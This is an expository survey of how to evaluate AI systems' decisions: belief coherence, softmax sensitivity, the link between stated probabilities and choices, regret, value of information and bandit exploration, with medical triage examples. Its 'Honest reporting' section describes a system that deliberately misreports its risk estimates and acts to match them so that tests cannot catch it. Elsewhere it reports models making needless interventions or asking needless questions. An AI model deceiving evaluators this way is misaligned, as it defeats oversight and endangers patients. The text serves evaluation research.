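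The test assumes that all payoffs are in money, that the system isn't risk-seeking, and that a dollar is worth the same to it in every state. Someone with a leaky roof might break the last assumption, because they might want $20 for repairs if it rains but, once those are covered, prefer money for dry days. This person could make both purchases without changing their estimate of rain. Echenique and Saito provide a weaker version of the test that allows for such cases, so the evaluator should decide beforehand whether the value of money depends on the state.

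Andrews turns the test into a score called *E*. The evaluator picks a number *e* between 0 and 1, and counts one payoff as larger than another only if *e* times the first is still larger than the second. *E* is the highest *e* at which the purchases pass. In the example, the larger payoff in each pair is exactly twice the smaller one, so the contradiction disappears when *e* is lowered to 0.5, and *E* is 0.5.

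But *E* doesn't measure how far apart the implied beliefs are. If the prices had been 51 and 49 cents, the same orders would have implied a chance of rain of at least 51% and at most 49%. *E* would still be 0.5, even though that conflict is trivial. Andrews also describes a 2023 index by Echenique, Imai and Saito that measures how much beliefs or prices would have to change between purchases to explain the choices. This index would distinguish the two cases, so an evaluator could report it alongside *E*.

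In August 2026 Andrews wrote that nobody appeared to have run this kind of test on a language model's choices. The test would take few resources to run, but passing it would show only that some belief explains the purchases. A program that always spends half its budget on each ticket would pass even if it gives a 90% chance of rain when asked, because it buys as if the chance were 50%. The evaluator should therefore also ask for the probability and check it against the purchases. For example, a risk-averse system that states 50% shouldn't buy more rain tickets than dry ones when rain tickets cost more.

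### How closely choices follow expected utility

Hardly any real system follows SEU without exception, so an evaluator may want to know how closely its choices follow the rule. Helzner calls this SEU sensitivity and represents it by a number α. His model assumes that a system chooses action *a* with this probability:

P(*a*) = exp(α × SEU(*a*)) ÷ Σ exp(α × SEU(*b*)), summing over every available action *b*.

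This formula is known as softmax. Suppose one action has an expected utility of 0.7 and the other 0.5. The system picks the better action 88% of the time if its sensitivity, α, is 10, and 60% of the time if α is 2. It chooses at random when α is zero, and comes closer to always picking the better action as α grows.

*From Decision Quality to SEU Sensitivity* (Helzner, 2026) distinguishes sensitivity from accuracy using an example with three actions, whose expected utilities are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.20. A system with a sensitivity of 10 picks the best action about 55% of the time, the second-best about 45% of the time, and the worst almost never. Another system might pick the best action 55% of the time and the worst 45% of the time. Both are 55% accurate, but the first system's mistakes are nearly harmless, while the second's are serious.

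The estimate of α depends on the scale of the utilities, because doubling every utility and halving α would predict the same choices. *Abstract Formulation of the SEU Sensitivity Model* (2026) therefore fixes the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1, which makes α also depend on which outcomes the problem includes. If an evaluator added an outcome so bad that the gap between 0.7 and 0.5 shrank to 0.02, a system that still chose the better action 88% of the time would have a sensitivity of 100 instead of 10. We would therefore learn very little from comparing the α of a system that sorts insurance claims with the α of one that picks restaurants.

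Even on a fixed scale, choices don't reveal the reasons behind them. Suppose a system chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that leads to either the best outcome or the worst. It takes the gamble 88% of the time. All of these explanations fit:

| Chance of the best outcome, as the system sees it | Utility of the certain outcome | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.5 | 10 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 10 |
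| 90% | 0.5 | 5 |

More varied problems narrow the possibilities, but more for some quantities than for others. In simulations where Helzner knew the true values, his method recovered α well, given his assumptions, but gave little information about beliefs and utilities separately.

One remedy is to add gambles with stated odds, because then only the utilities are unknown. Helzner (2026) says in *SEU Sensitivity* that this resolves the problem, and with unlimited data an evaluator could learn the utilities this way. But in his July paper, replacing some of the choices with such gambles narrowed the range of plausible utilities by less than 1% and didn't make the estimate of α more precise.

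An evaluator can avoid much of this difficulty by putting the probabilities and the principal's costs in the prompt. The evaluator then knows the expected utilities, and α measures how closely the system follows the principal's numbers. But this doesn't test how the system uses its own beliefs.

### Temperature and sensitivity

Helzner tried his method on two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since replaced. Each model sorted insurance claims and chose between bets on urns like Ellsberg's. He varied the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, and collected about 300 choices at each of five temperatures. Helzner (2026), in *Factorial Synthesis*, reports how α changed as the temperature rose:

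| Model and task | Change in α per unit of temperature | 90% interval | Probability that α declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insurance | −30.8 | −65.5 to −8.3 | 99% |
| GPT-4o, urns | −48.0 | −90.2 to −12.5 | 98% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, insurance | −3.6 | −53.6 to 38.5 | 56% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, urns | −18.8 | −65.3 to 24.5 | 77% |

GPT-4o's choices followed expected utility less closely at higher temperatures in both tasks. This is mainly a sign that the method works, since making a model's words more random should also make its choices more random. Temperature had no clear effect on Claude's choices in either task.

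The evidence that temperature affects the two models differently is weaker. The probability that GPT-4o's decline was steeper than Claude's was about 82% for insurance and 80% for the urns. But GPT-4o was tested at temperatures up to 1.5 and Claude only up to 1, and over the range they share, the probability for the urns drops to 61%. The same temperature may also produce different amounts of randomness in the two models. Helzner combined the four studies only after the first result had failed to replicate, and he calls the comparison exploratory.

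The urn results also can't show whether the models preferred known odds, because his formula assumes they follow SEU. A system that consistently used maxmin expected utility could look like one that follows SEU inconsistently.

*Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026) reports that telling a system in its prompt to maximise expected utility didn't raise its sensitivity, α. At most temperatures, the estimates of α were lower with the instruction than without it, though the evidence isn't conclusive.

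### What a decision reveals beyond the stated probability

Another approach is to ask the system how probable an outcome is and test whether its answer could explain its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* without assuming or estimating the system's preferences, unlike in their study of the preferences behind diagnoses. Their test requires knowing what happened in each case.

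Their first condition is that the stated probability should contain everything the system knows about the outcome that affects its decision. Suppose a medical system gives 100 patients a 10% chance of being ill, then treats some and discharges the rest:

| Decision | Patients | Number who are ill | Share who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat | 20 | 6 | 30% |
| Discharge | 80 | 4 | 5% |

The 10% probability is perfectly calibrated, since 10 of the 100 patients are ill. But the system could clearly identify some of the sicker patients, and it used that information when deciding whom to treat. If it had considered all 100 equally likely to be ill, we could learn nothing more about who was ill from its decision. Statisticians would say that the 10% isn't a sufficient statistic for the decision.

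This reasoning works whatever losses the system assigns to the outcomes. If two patients have the same chance of being ill, each action has the same expected loss for both, whether the loss from a missed illness is 2 or 200. The system should therefore be equally likely to treat either patient. It may choose partly at random, but the randomness shouldn't favour the patient who turns out to be ill.

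The second condition is that decisions should change in the right direction as the stated probability rises. If the only options are to treat or discharge, the system should never become less likely to treat as its stated probability of illness goes up. This is more complicated if the system can also refer patients, because referrals can rise and then fall as illness becomes more likely.

To handle this, we can give each action a number for how much better its result is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. With the triage costs used earlier, discharge gets −10, because it costs 10 if the patient is ill and nothing otherwise. Referral gets 0 and treatment gets 1. As the stated probability of illness rises, the average of these numbers over the system's choices should not fall. Yamin and colleagues use a computer to search for any set of numbers that meets this condition, rather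 than assuming these ones, and a system fails only if none exists.

Both conditions are necessary. A system that gave random probabilities and made random decisions would meet the first one, because its decisions would contain no information about the patient. Yamin and colleagues prove that a system meets both conditions exactly when it is indistinguishable from a roughly rational agent that believes the stated probabilities. Their definition of such an agent is broad enough to include Helzner's softmax model and agents that guard against the worst case.

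### Results from four diagnosis tasks

The researchers used real patient records for two tasks, diagnosing structural heart disease and diabetes. For the other two, which concerned babies and children with a fever or persistent crying, they used cases from statistical models built by a paediatrics expert. They tested GPT-5 (with minimal and high reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout on 200 cases per task, with five repetitions. Each model estimated the probability of the condition and, in a separate conversation, decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer.

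All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers trained a program to predict the real diagnosis from the model's stated probability, then added the model's decision as an input and measured how much the prediction error fell.

| Model | Average fall in error from adding the decision | Tasks where choices clearly moved in the right direction |
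|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

The stated probabilities left out only a little information for the strongest models. The improvement was clearly above zero in just 8 of the 16 combinations, and its average ranged from 2.1% for fever to 16.3% for heart disease.

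For the second condition, choices moved clearly in the right direction at every step in 9 of the 16 combinations. Results for six others were consistent with choices that sometimes stayed the same but never moved the wrong way. Only Llama 4 Scout on fever violated the condition, by a small margin.

Recalibrating the probabilities didn't fix the first problem, because recalibration can't supply missing information. The researchers also checked whether each model's probabilities were coherent with each other. Models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one, which is further evidence that evaluators need both kinds of test.

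A system can fail the first condition even when it reports its beliefs honestly. It might treat older patients more readily because it considers a missed illness worse for them. If older patients are also ill more often than the system realises, its decisions will predict illness even though it gave its honest estimate. Yamin and colleagues exclude this possibility by assuming that how bad a result is depends only on the action and the diagnosis. Some restriction of this kind is needed, because otherwise any decisions would pass the test.

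Randomness is another possible cause. The models gave their probabilities and decisions in separate conversations, and a model might estimate a patient's risk at 5% in one and 15% in the other. Because each estimate is partly noise, a decision based on a second estimate can add information to the stated probability.

### One belief behind many answers

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) measured how much these estimates vary. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. A model may therefore not have one fixed belief about a patient before it starts reasoning.

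This suggests a way to improve the test by Yamin and colleagues. The evaluator could let the model reason once, copy the conversation, and ask for the probability in one copy and the decision in the other. Neither answer could then influence the other, but both would follow from the same reasoning. Smolin and Wilder generally predicted a model's answers better when they used copies in this way than when they used answers that followed different reasoning.

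The main experiment tested whether a single hidden belief could explain many answers. Models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a game with secret roles, and predicting the results of social science experiments. Three questions asked how likely something was, and the other 13 asked for a decision. The researchers estimated the model's belief from one group of answers and used that belief to predict the other group.

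For the most capable models, these predictions put between 80% and 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two hidden numbers instead of one didn't noticeably improve the predictions. The best models' stated probabilities also reflected the hidden belief well. A single stated probability provided more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers together. Weaker models did much worse on both measures.

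These figures may make the models look more coherent than they are. All 16 questions concern the same event, so almost any competent system would give related answers. For instance, a patient's old age and diabetes should affect every answer about kidney disease.

A harder test is whether the model applies the same standard when the wording changes. Smolin and Wilder gave the models equivalent instructions in three forms:

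- act if the probability is above 20%;
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm;
- accept a bet that wins 4 points if the event happens and loses 1 if it doesn't.

A system that minimises expected cost would act whenever the probability is above 20% under all three wordings. Weaker models used different cut-offs for different wordings, and often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. These differences largely disappeared in the strongest models, such as GPT-5.6 Terra.

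The cut-off matters because a system can be predictable without following instructions. Suppose a hospital asked for a kidney test whenever the probability of disease was above 20%, but the system always ordered one above 35% and never below. Its belief would predict its decisions perfectly, but it would fail to test many patients the hospital wanted tested.

### Sensible choices based on poor estimates

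Even a system whose choices follow from its beliefs can get bad results. In an experiment in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, researchers offered models a series of nine contracts, each for a coding task. A model that accepted a contract gained $1 if it succeeded and lost $1 if it failed. The researchers ran 512 of these series and chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half.

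Suppose a model earns $1 if it succeeds at a task and loses $1 if it fails. To maximise its expected profit, it should accept any task where it estimates its chance of success at more than 50%. At an estimate of 80%, its expected profit is 60 cents. But if it gives that estimate for every task and succeeds at only half of them, it will make nothing on average. The tested models made this kind of mistake. Their choices fitted the probabilities they stated, but those probabilities were too high and stayed too high after repeated failures.

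Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to earn more. By the fifth contract it was accepting only about half the offers, but its stated confidence had fallen much less, and it hadn't become better at telling which tasks it could solve. The researchers attributed the change in behaviour to risk aversion. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour, and its profit stayed close to zero.

The experiment is stronger evidence that stated confidence influences decisions than that models weigh gains and losses correctly, because the researchers allowed any attitude to risk. They also turned off hidden reasoning, so that models couldn't solve a task before estimating their chance of success.

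### Honest reporting

A system can pass the test by Yamin and colleagues while misreporting its beliefs. Suppose it reports the square root of its real estimate:

| Real estimate | Reported probability |
|---|---|
| 4% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 64% | 80% |

Each report corresponds to exactly one real estimate, so the reports contain all the information in the estimates. They also put the patients in the same order. Any decisions by the system that follow from its real estimates will therefore meet both conditions, even though nearly every report is false.

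Suppose a system reports a 20% chance of illness for patients when its real estimate is 4%. If the real estimate is accurate, a calibration check would show that only 4% of these patients are ill. But the check couldn't show whether the system misreported its belief or had an inaccurate one.

The evaluator can learn more by telling the system how bad each error is. If a missed illness is four times as bad as a needless treatment, the system should treat patients whose chance of illness is above 20%. This system would apply that threshold to its real estimates, so it would start treating patients when its reported probability reached about 45%. The evaluator could then tell that the system was either ignoring what it was told about the errors or misreporting its estimates.

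A more sophisticated system could avoid even this by, for example, estimating a patient's risk at 40%, reporting 5%, and discharging the patient as if 5% were its real belief. Its report and its decision would match, so it would look like an honest system that had overlooked the illness. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't rule out this kind of deliberate deception. They suggest that examining a model's internal workings could complement the test, but many methods for doing so rely on labelled examples, which makes it harder to tell whether the information they find is the model's own belief.

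## Measuring what a poor decision costs

Tests of beliefs, preferences and choices can find a system's mistakes, but the number of mistakes is a poor guide to the harm they do. Suppose one triage system discharges ten patients who each have a 6% chance of being ill, and another discharges one patient who has a 40% chance. With the losses used earlier (10 for a missed illness, 1 for a needless treatment and 0.5 for a referral), both systems should have referred these patients. Discharging someone at 6% has an expected loss of 0.60, which is 0.10 more than a referral, so the ten mistakes add 1 to the expected loss in total. Discharging someone at 40% has an expected loss of 4, so that single mistake adds 3.5, more than the other system's ten mistakes combined.

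Contradictions also vary in what they cost, so an evaluator who has to decide which faults to repair first needs a price for each.

### Regret with the same evidence

That price is the decision's regret, the value lost compared with a stated benchmark. For a single decision, a fair benchmark is an agent that has the same evidence and the same costs, and that reasons perfectly. The expected regret of an action *a*, given evidence *e*, is:

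*R*(*a*) = Σ *p*(*s*|*e*) × *L*(*a*, *s*) − the minimum, over every available action *b*, of Σ *p*(*s*|*e*) × *L*(*b*, *s*).

Here *L* is the loss, and *p*(*s*|*e*) is the probability of state *s* that the evidence justifies, regardless of the probability the system assigns. Discharging a patient whose records justify an 8% chance of illness has a regret of 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30.

Regret in hindsight uses a harsher benchmark, the action that turned out best once everyone knows whether the patient was ill.

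| Action | Hindsight regret if ill | Hindsight regret if healthy | Average at an 8% chance of illness | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Treat | 0 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Refer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |

For every action, the average hindsight regret is exactly 0.50 higher than the expected regret. The extra 0.50 arises because the records don't show whether the patient is ill, so no system using them could avoid it. Judging a system by hindsight regret therefore means counting its lack of information as a mistake.

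Hindsight regret is still useful for comparing two systems on the same large group of patients. The part of the regret due to ignorance is the same for both, so it cancels out, and the evaluator can identify the better system from outcomes alone. The evaluator needs the justified probabilities to measure how far that system falls short of the best possible decisions, and these usually come from records of similar patients. If the records support any probability from 6% to 10%, the regret of discharge is between 0.10 and 0.50, and the evaluator should report that range.

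### Losses through belief and through choice

Suppose two systems assess this patient and both choose discharge. One estimates a 4% chance of illness and the other 8%. Both decisions have a regret of 0.30, but the faults are different. The first system's estimate is wrong, though discharge is the right choice given that estimate, because at 4% discharge has an expected loss of 0.40 and referral 0.50. The second system's estimate is right, but it chose discharge when referral has the lower expected loss at 8%.

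To split the loss, the evaluator finds the action that would be best if the stated probability were right and calculates that action's expected loss at the justified probability. The loss through belief is this figure minus the lowest expected loss available. The loss through choice is the expected loss of the system's actual action minus the same figure. The two parts always add up to the expected regret.

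| Stated probability | Best action at that probability | Actual action | Loss through belief | Loss through choice | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | Discharge | Discharge | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 8% | Refer | Discharge | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20% | Refer | Refer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | Discharge | Refer | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0 |

Better probabilities would fix the system in the top row but would not help the one below it, which needs a more reliable way of choosing an action based on a probability. The system that gives a probability of 20% is badly wrong about the patient. A Brier score would penalise that error, even though it does no harm here because referral is the best action at both 8% and 20%.

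In the bottom row, two errors cancel out. The system underestimates the risk, then refers the patient even though discharge would be the better choice by its own estimate. An evaluator who measured only total regret would find nothing wrong, and an engineer who made the system's choices follow its beliefs would raise its regret from 0 to 0.30.

The split assumes that the system acts on the probability it states. If the system misreports its belief, the split will assign some of the loss to the wrong category.

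### What information is worth

The expected loss from not knowing whether the patient is ill is also the most that finding out can be worth. The value of information is the lowest expected loss achievable without it minus the lowest achievable with it. With a perfect test, a hospital would treat the patient with the 8% risk if ill and discharge the patient if healthy, for a loss of zero. Without the test, its best option is to refer the patient, for a loss of 0.50, so a perfect test is worth 0.50.

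Real tests make mistakes. Suppose a test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones.

1. Of all patients with an 8% risk, 7.2% are ill and test positive, and 9.2% are healthy and test positive. A positive result therefore means a 7.2/16.4, or 44%, chance of illness. Referral is still the best action, with a loss of 0.50.
2. The other 83.6% test negative, and only 0.8% of all patients are ill and test negative. A negative result means a chance of illness of about 1%, so discharge is best, with a loss of about 0.10.
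3. The average loss is 0.164 × 0.50 + 0.836 × 0.096 = 0.16, so the test is worth about 0.34.

Information is worth nothing if it can't change the decision. Suppose a patient has an estimated 20% chance of illness, and a scan will change that estimate to either 15% or 25%. The hospital will know more after the scan, but it should refer the patient either way.

This gives the evaluator a way to judge whether a system should act, defer to a specialist or ask for more information. If a perfect test costs 0.20, the right step depends on the chance of illness:

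| Chance of illness | Best action without the test | Expected loss of that action | Value of the test | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Discharge | 0.10 | 0.10 | Discharge |
| 8% | Refer | 0.50 | 0.50 | Test |
| 90% | Treat | 0.10 | 0.10 | Treat |

At this price, the test is worth ordering when the chance of illness is between 2% and 80%. Ordering it at 1% has a regret of 0.10, because the hospital pays 0.20 to avoid an expected loss of 0.10. Referring the patient at 8% without testing has a regret of 0.30. The evaluator can therefore penalize needless tests as well as missed ones. The same applies to an assistant's questions, which mostly take up the user's time.

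### Models that ask when they should act

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of this judgement that leaves out prices. Suppose an assistant is choosing an apartment for a group that hasn't said which of two features matters more. If the same apartment is best either way, the assistant should choose it. If the best apartment depends on which feature matters more, the assistant should ask. If no apartment meets the group's budget and commute limits, asking more about taste won't help, so the assistant should propose the smallest permitted change to the limits.

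The researchers wrote 4,320 tasks about apartments, meetings, sharing out objects and matching people. The tasks came in pairs that differed in whether the model could act straight away. A program worked out the right answer to each. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of tasks, but it got both members of a pair right only 85.6% of the time. Most errors by Astra and Claude Sonnet 5 were needless interventions:

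| Model | Errors when it should have acted | Errors when it should have asked or proposed a change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 303 of 2,160 (14.0%) | 18 of 2,160 (0.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 468 of 2,160 (21.7%) | 83 of 2,160 (3.8%) |

Some of these errors came from how the prompt described the answer. On half of the tasks, Li and colleagues also tried a prompt that spelled out every field the answer needed. Claude's share of right decisions rose from 85.7% to 90.6%, and to 94.2% when the prompt also required supporting evidence. The prompt's wording affected the checks on the content of answers even more. Astra correctly decided to change a limit in all 720 tasks that called for it, but every answer failed the full check because it left out a required field that the original prompt hadn't described clearly.

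When one action is best in every possible case, asking has no value, so a needless question in this test would also be a mistake if asking had any cost at all. The rule is less reliable when the best action differs between cases. Under the rule, the system should then always ask, even if one case is 99% likely and the wrong apartment would be only slightly worse. Suppose the wrong choice would cost the group $50. Going with the likelier case has an expected loss of 50 cents, so a question that takes up $5 of the group's time isn't worth asking. A system that chose without asking would serve the group better but fail the test.

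### Regret over many decisions

Some information comes only from acting. An insurer that wants to know which of two letters gets more replies has to send both and count. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The chooser picks one option at a time and sees only that option's result, so each pick has to serve both to get a good result now and to learn which option is better.

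Suppose letter A gets a reply 50% of the time and letter B 70%, but the system choosing between them doesn't know this. Each time it sends A, it loses 0.2 of a reply on average. Cumulative regret adds up these losses. If *μ** is the success rate of the best option and *μ*ₜ is the rate of the option chosen in round *t*, the cumulative regret after *T* rounds is:

*R*(*T*) = Σ (*μ** − *μ*ₜ), summing from *t* = 1 to *T*.

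| Rule | Expected regret after 100 letters |
|---|---|
| Always send A | 20 replies |
| Alternate | 10 replies |
| Send each 10 times, then keep the one with more replies | 4.9 replies |
| Always send B | 0 |

In the third row, the trial period loses 10 × 0.2 = 2 replies. With only ten letters of each kind, the system will settle on the wrong one about 18% of the time (if it breaks ties with a coin flip), which loses about 2.9 more on average.

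A greedy rule, which sends each letter once and then always uses the one with the better record, can settle permanently on the worse letter. There is a 15% chance that A gets a reply the first time and B doesn't. B's record is then zero and A's can never fall that low, so the system never sends B again. It then loses 19.8 replies over 100 letters, and the loss keeps growing for as long as the insurer uses the system. A good rule keeps testing the letter that looks worse, but less and less often, so that cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of letters. If regret is 10 after 100 letters and 100 after 10,000, the average per letter has fallen from 0.1 to 0.01.

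Success rates may also change over time, perhaps because someone is responding to the system. Researchers then usually compare the system's total loss with that of the single action that would have done best over the whole period. A rule is called "no-regret" if the average difference per round falls towards zero, or below it, whatever the sequence of losses.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, applied this standard to GPT-4 and other models of the time. After each round, they showed the model the loss from every action. Regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds in most tests. In one sequence, the high-loss action alternated so that always choosing the action with the lowest total loss so far was wrong nearly every time. GPT-4 followed the pattern and did well. But it failed when the experimenters assigned a loss of 10 to whichever of two actions it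 favoured. The best defence in that test is to choose each action with equal probability, for an average loss of 5.

A "no-regret" system could still be wrong half the time in the alternating sequence, because that is enough to match the best single action. A short test also can't prove that average regret will reach zero. Park and colleagues partly checked whether the average was falling, but an average that falls from 1.3 towards 0.3 will pass that check and still leave a loss of 0.3 in every later round.

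### Language models that stop exploring

In early tests, language models often got stuck, as the greedy rule does. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 five buttons, one of which paid out 60% of the time and the others 40%. Of the many prompts they tried, only one led a model to explore well. The model was GPT-4, and the prompt included a hint to explore, a summary of each button's results, and an instruction to reason step by step.

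Their results also show why total reward can mislead. With the basic prompt, GPT-4 had a higher median reward after 100 rounds than a standard bandit algorithm (0.63 against 0.55, on a scale adjusted for the possible payouts). But in half of its ten runs, GPT-4 never pressed the best button in the last 50 rounds, compared with 2% of the algorithm's runs. It had found the best button early in some runs, and the high rewards from those runs hid the failures in the others. When Krishnamurthy and colleagues extended the test to 500 rounds, GPT-4's reward fell well behind the algorithm's. An evaluator with the budget for only a short test can learn more from how often a system abandons the best option than from its total reward.

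Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, looked for the cause in Gemma 2, a family of small and medium-sized models from Google. With ten options and 50 rounds, the larger models tried only 65% of the options on average. The researchers then told the largest model to use the upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the model has tried less. The model identified the right option in 87% of its calculations. But even after correct calculations, it picked the best option it had already tried (58%) much more often than the one it had just identified (21%), so this loss came from its choices rather than its calculations.

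Newer models have had trouble with harder searches. JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, gave models a fixed number of queries to find the best solution to a hidden problem, with decoys that looked good early on. They compared the models with simple search programs that were a few lines long. These are the scores with 48 queries, where 1 is the best possible:

| Task | GPT-5 | Simple program |
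|---|---|---|
| Find the highest point of a hidden curve | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Find the best reward in a branching tree | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Satisfy as many hidden conditions as possible | 0.78 | 0.84 |

GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the researchers ran it without its reasoning mode, so these scores don't show how well the best current systems would do. However, smaller versions of GPT-5 that used reasoning also scored lower than the rival programs. The researchers designed both the decoys and these programs, which may have favoured the programs.

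Option names can make a model's exploration look better or worse than it is. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested Qwen3 models with helpful and misleading labels. When the labels implied an order, Qwen3-32B's normalised regret after nine turns was 0.00 with helpful labels and 0.79 with misleading ones. Low regret with helpful labels may therefore mean only that the model guessed correctly from the names. An insurer whose letters are called "standard" and "improved" should also test the system with neutral names.

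In a bandit problem, a player can score poorly by gathering too little evidence or by misreading it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* with a game in which test presses earned nothing. One of four buttons showed red 90% of the time and the others 50%. After 2 to 15 presses, the player had to name the biased button. If one press of button A shows red, the chance that A is biased rises from 25% to 0.9/(0.9 + 3 × 0.5) = 37.5%.

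A perfect player wins 67.8% of these games. Suppose a model wins 50%, and a perfect reasoner who saw the results of the model's own presses would have won 60%. The model then lost 10 percentage points through poor inference, which is its regret against an agent with the same evidence. It lost the other 7.8 points by pressing the wrong buttons. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by an average of 10.9 points but the loss from poor presses by only 3.0. Several reasoning models drew conclusions at least as well as people, but every model chose worse presses than people did.

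### Calling errors irrational

*In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (Qian and He, June 2026) measures the loss from reasoning failures in general. It defines "rational value risk" as the expected utility of a rational reasoner's answers minus that of the model's answers. Qian and He want to separate irrationality from bad values because, they argue, a model may have absorbed the right values in training and still fail to act on them.

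For mathematics and coding, a correct answer has a utility of 1 and a wrong one 0. In conversation, an answer scores 1 if a judge prefers it to a reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Here are some of the results (the last column reflects rounding):

| Test | Model | Rational benchmark | Model's score | Rational value risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 0.958 | 0.042 |
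| Competition mathematics (MathArena) | Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 0.115 | 0.885 |
| Competition mathematics (MathArena) | GPT-5.5 | 1 | 0.569 | 0.431 |
| Conversation (UltraFeedback), outside judge | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.713 | 0.504 | 0.208 |
| Conversation (UltraFeedback), model as its own judge | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.567 | 0.533 | 0.034 |
| Conversation (AlpacaEval), model as its own judge | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.970 | 0.972 | −0.002 |

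On mathematics and coding, the measure is the error rate. A model that can't solve a competition problem isn't irrational for failing, just as a triage system isn't irrational for missing a disease that the records don't reveal. The increase from 0.042 to 0.885 shows only that competition problems are harder.

The conversational results depend on whose answers stand in for a rational reasoner's. Qian and He used those of a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and their outside judge was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a related model that may share its preferences. The outside judge also can't separate irrationality from bad values, because a model whose values differ from the judge's would lose points even for answers that suit its own values. Letting each model judge itself comes closer to testing answers against the model's own values, but models tend to favour their own answers. A rational reasoner could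 never do worse than the model being tested. DeepSeek's answers are only a substitute for a rational reasoner's, and the slightly negative score means they did worse than the model's, although the difference was well within the margin of error.

### The cost of thinking

A perfect reasoner is a fair benchmark only if thinking takes no time or resources. In 1995, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different benchmark, bounded optimality. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program that can run on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in the same environment. The expected utility takes delays and computing costs into account.

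Suppose a triage system quickly estimates a risk of 8% for a type of patient and refers them all, for an expected loss of 0.50 each. A longer analysis of the same records would change the estimate to 4% for half of them and 12% for the rest. The system would then discharge the patients at 4%, for a loss of 0.40, and still refer those at 12%, for a loss of 0.50, so the average loss would fall to 0.45. The quick program therefore has an average regret of 0.05 compared with a perfect reasoner. But if the extra computing and waiting add a loss of 0.15 per patient, the quick program is still better. If every medical loss were ten times larger and the analysis still added 0.15, it would save 0.50 and be worth doing.

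Measurements of real models show similar diminishing returns. When Qian and He let the model Tülu 3 reason for up to 256 tokens on school mathematics, it got 15.2% of the answers wrong, down from 85.8% with no reasoning. With up to 2,048 tokens, it still got 12.3% wrong. If a wrong answer costs $1, the longer limit saves about 3 cents per question, so it is worth using only if the extra computing and delay cost less than that.

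Deciding how long to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that decision. Bounded optimality avoids this regress by comparing whole programs. A developer can test the quick program and the slow one on past patients and install the better one. The installed program then never has to work out for each patient whether more thinking is worth the time.

A serious objection is that this standard can excuse almost any careless system. If patients have a 3% chance of illness on average, discharging everyone is the best possible program for a machine that can't read their records. A developer could also claim that the machine was too slow or its time too expensive. This is similar to redescribing outcomes until Allais's choices look consistent.

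The evaluator can limit such excuses by specifying the machine, time limit, penalty for delay and range of tasks before the test, then looking for a better program within those limits. Some of the failures above can't be excused this way. The Gemma model had already done the calculation when it chose a different option, so the computation required can't explain its choice. GPT-5 had as many queries as the simple search programs and used far more computation.

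The range of tasks matters. A short program for finding the top of a curve shows that GPT-5 was a poor choice for a company that only needs such searches. But the program can't answer email, so a fairer comparison for a general assistant is with the same model instructed to write and run the program. An evaluator can refute the claim that a system is bounded-optimal by finding one better program within the same limits, but proving the claim is almost impossible because the evaluator can't try every possible program.

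## Improving decisions without retraining the model

Once an evaluator knows where a system's losses come from, a developer can often reduce them without changing the model. The developer can put a better probability in the prompt, state the principal's costs there, or let the model supply only probabilities and have an ordinary program choose the action. The right repair depends on the fault. Here are three triage systems that all discharge a patient whose records support an 8% chance of illness:

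| What the system does | Fault | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates 4% and discharges | Its probability is wrong | Supply a better probability |
| Estimates 8%, but acts as if a missed illness cost 5 instead of 10 | Its costs aren't the hospital's | State the hospital's costs |
| Estimates 8% and has the hospital's costs, but discharges anyway | Its choice doesn't follow from its beliefs and costs | Have a program compute the action |

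The last two systems look identical in this one case. Over many patients, the system with the wrong costs discharges nearly every patient whose chance of illness is below 10% and refers those above it, while the other system has no clear threshold. To tell them apart, the evaluator has to work out which costs would explain a system's decisions.

### Inferring costs from decisions

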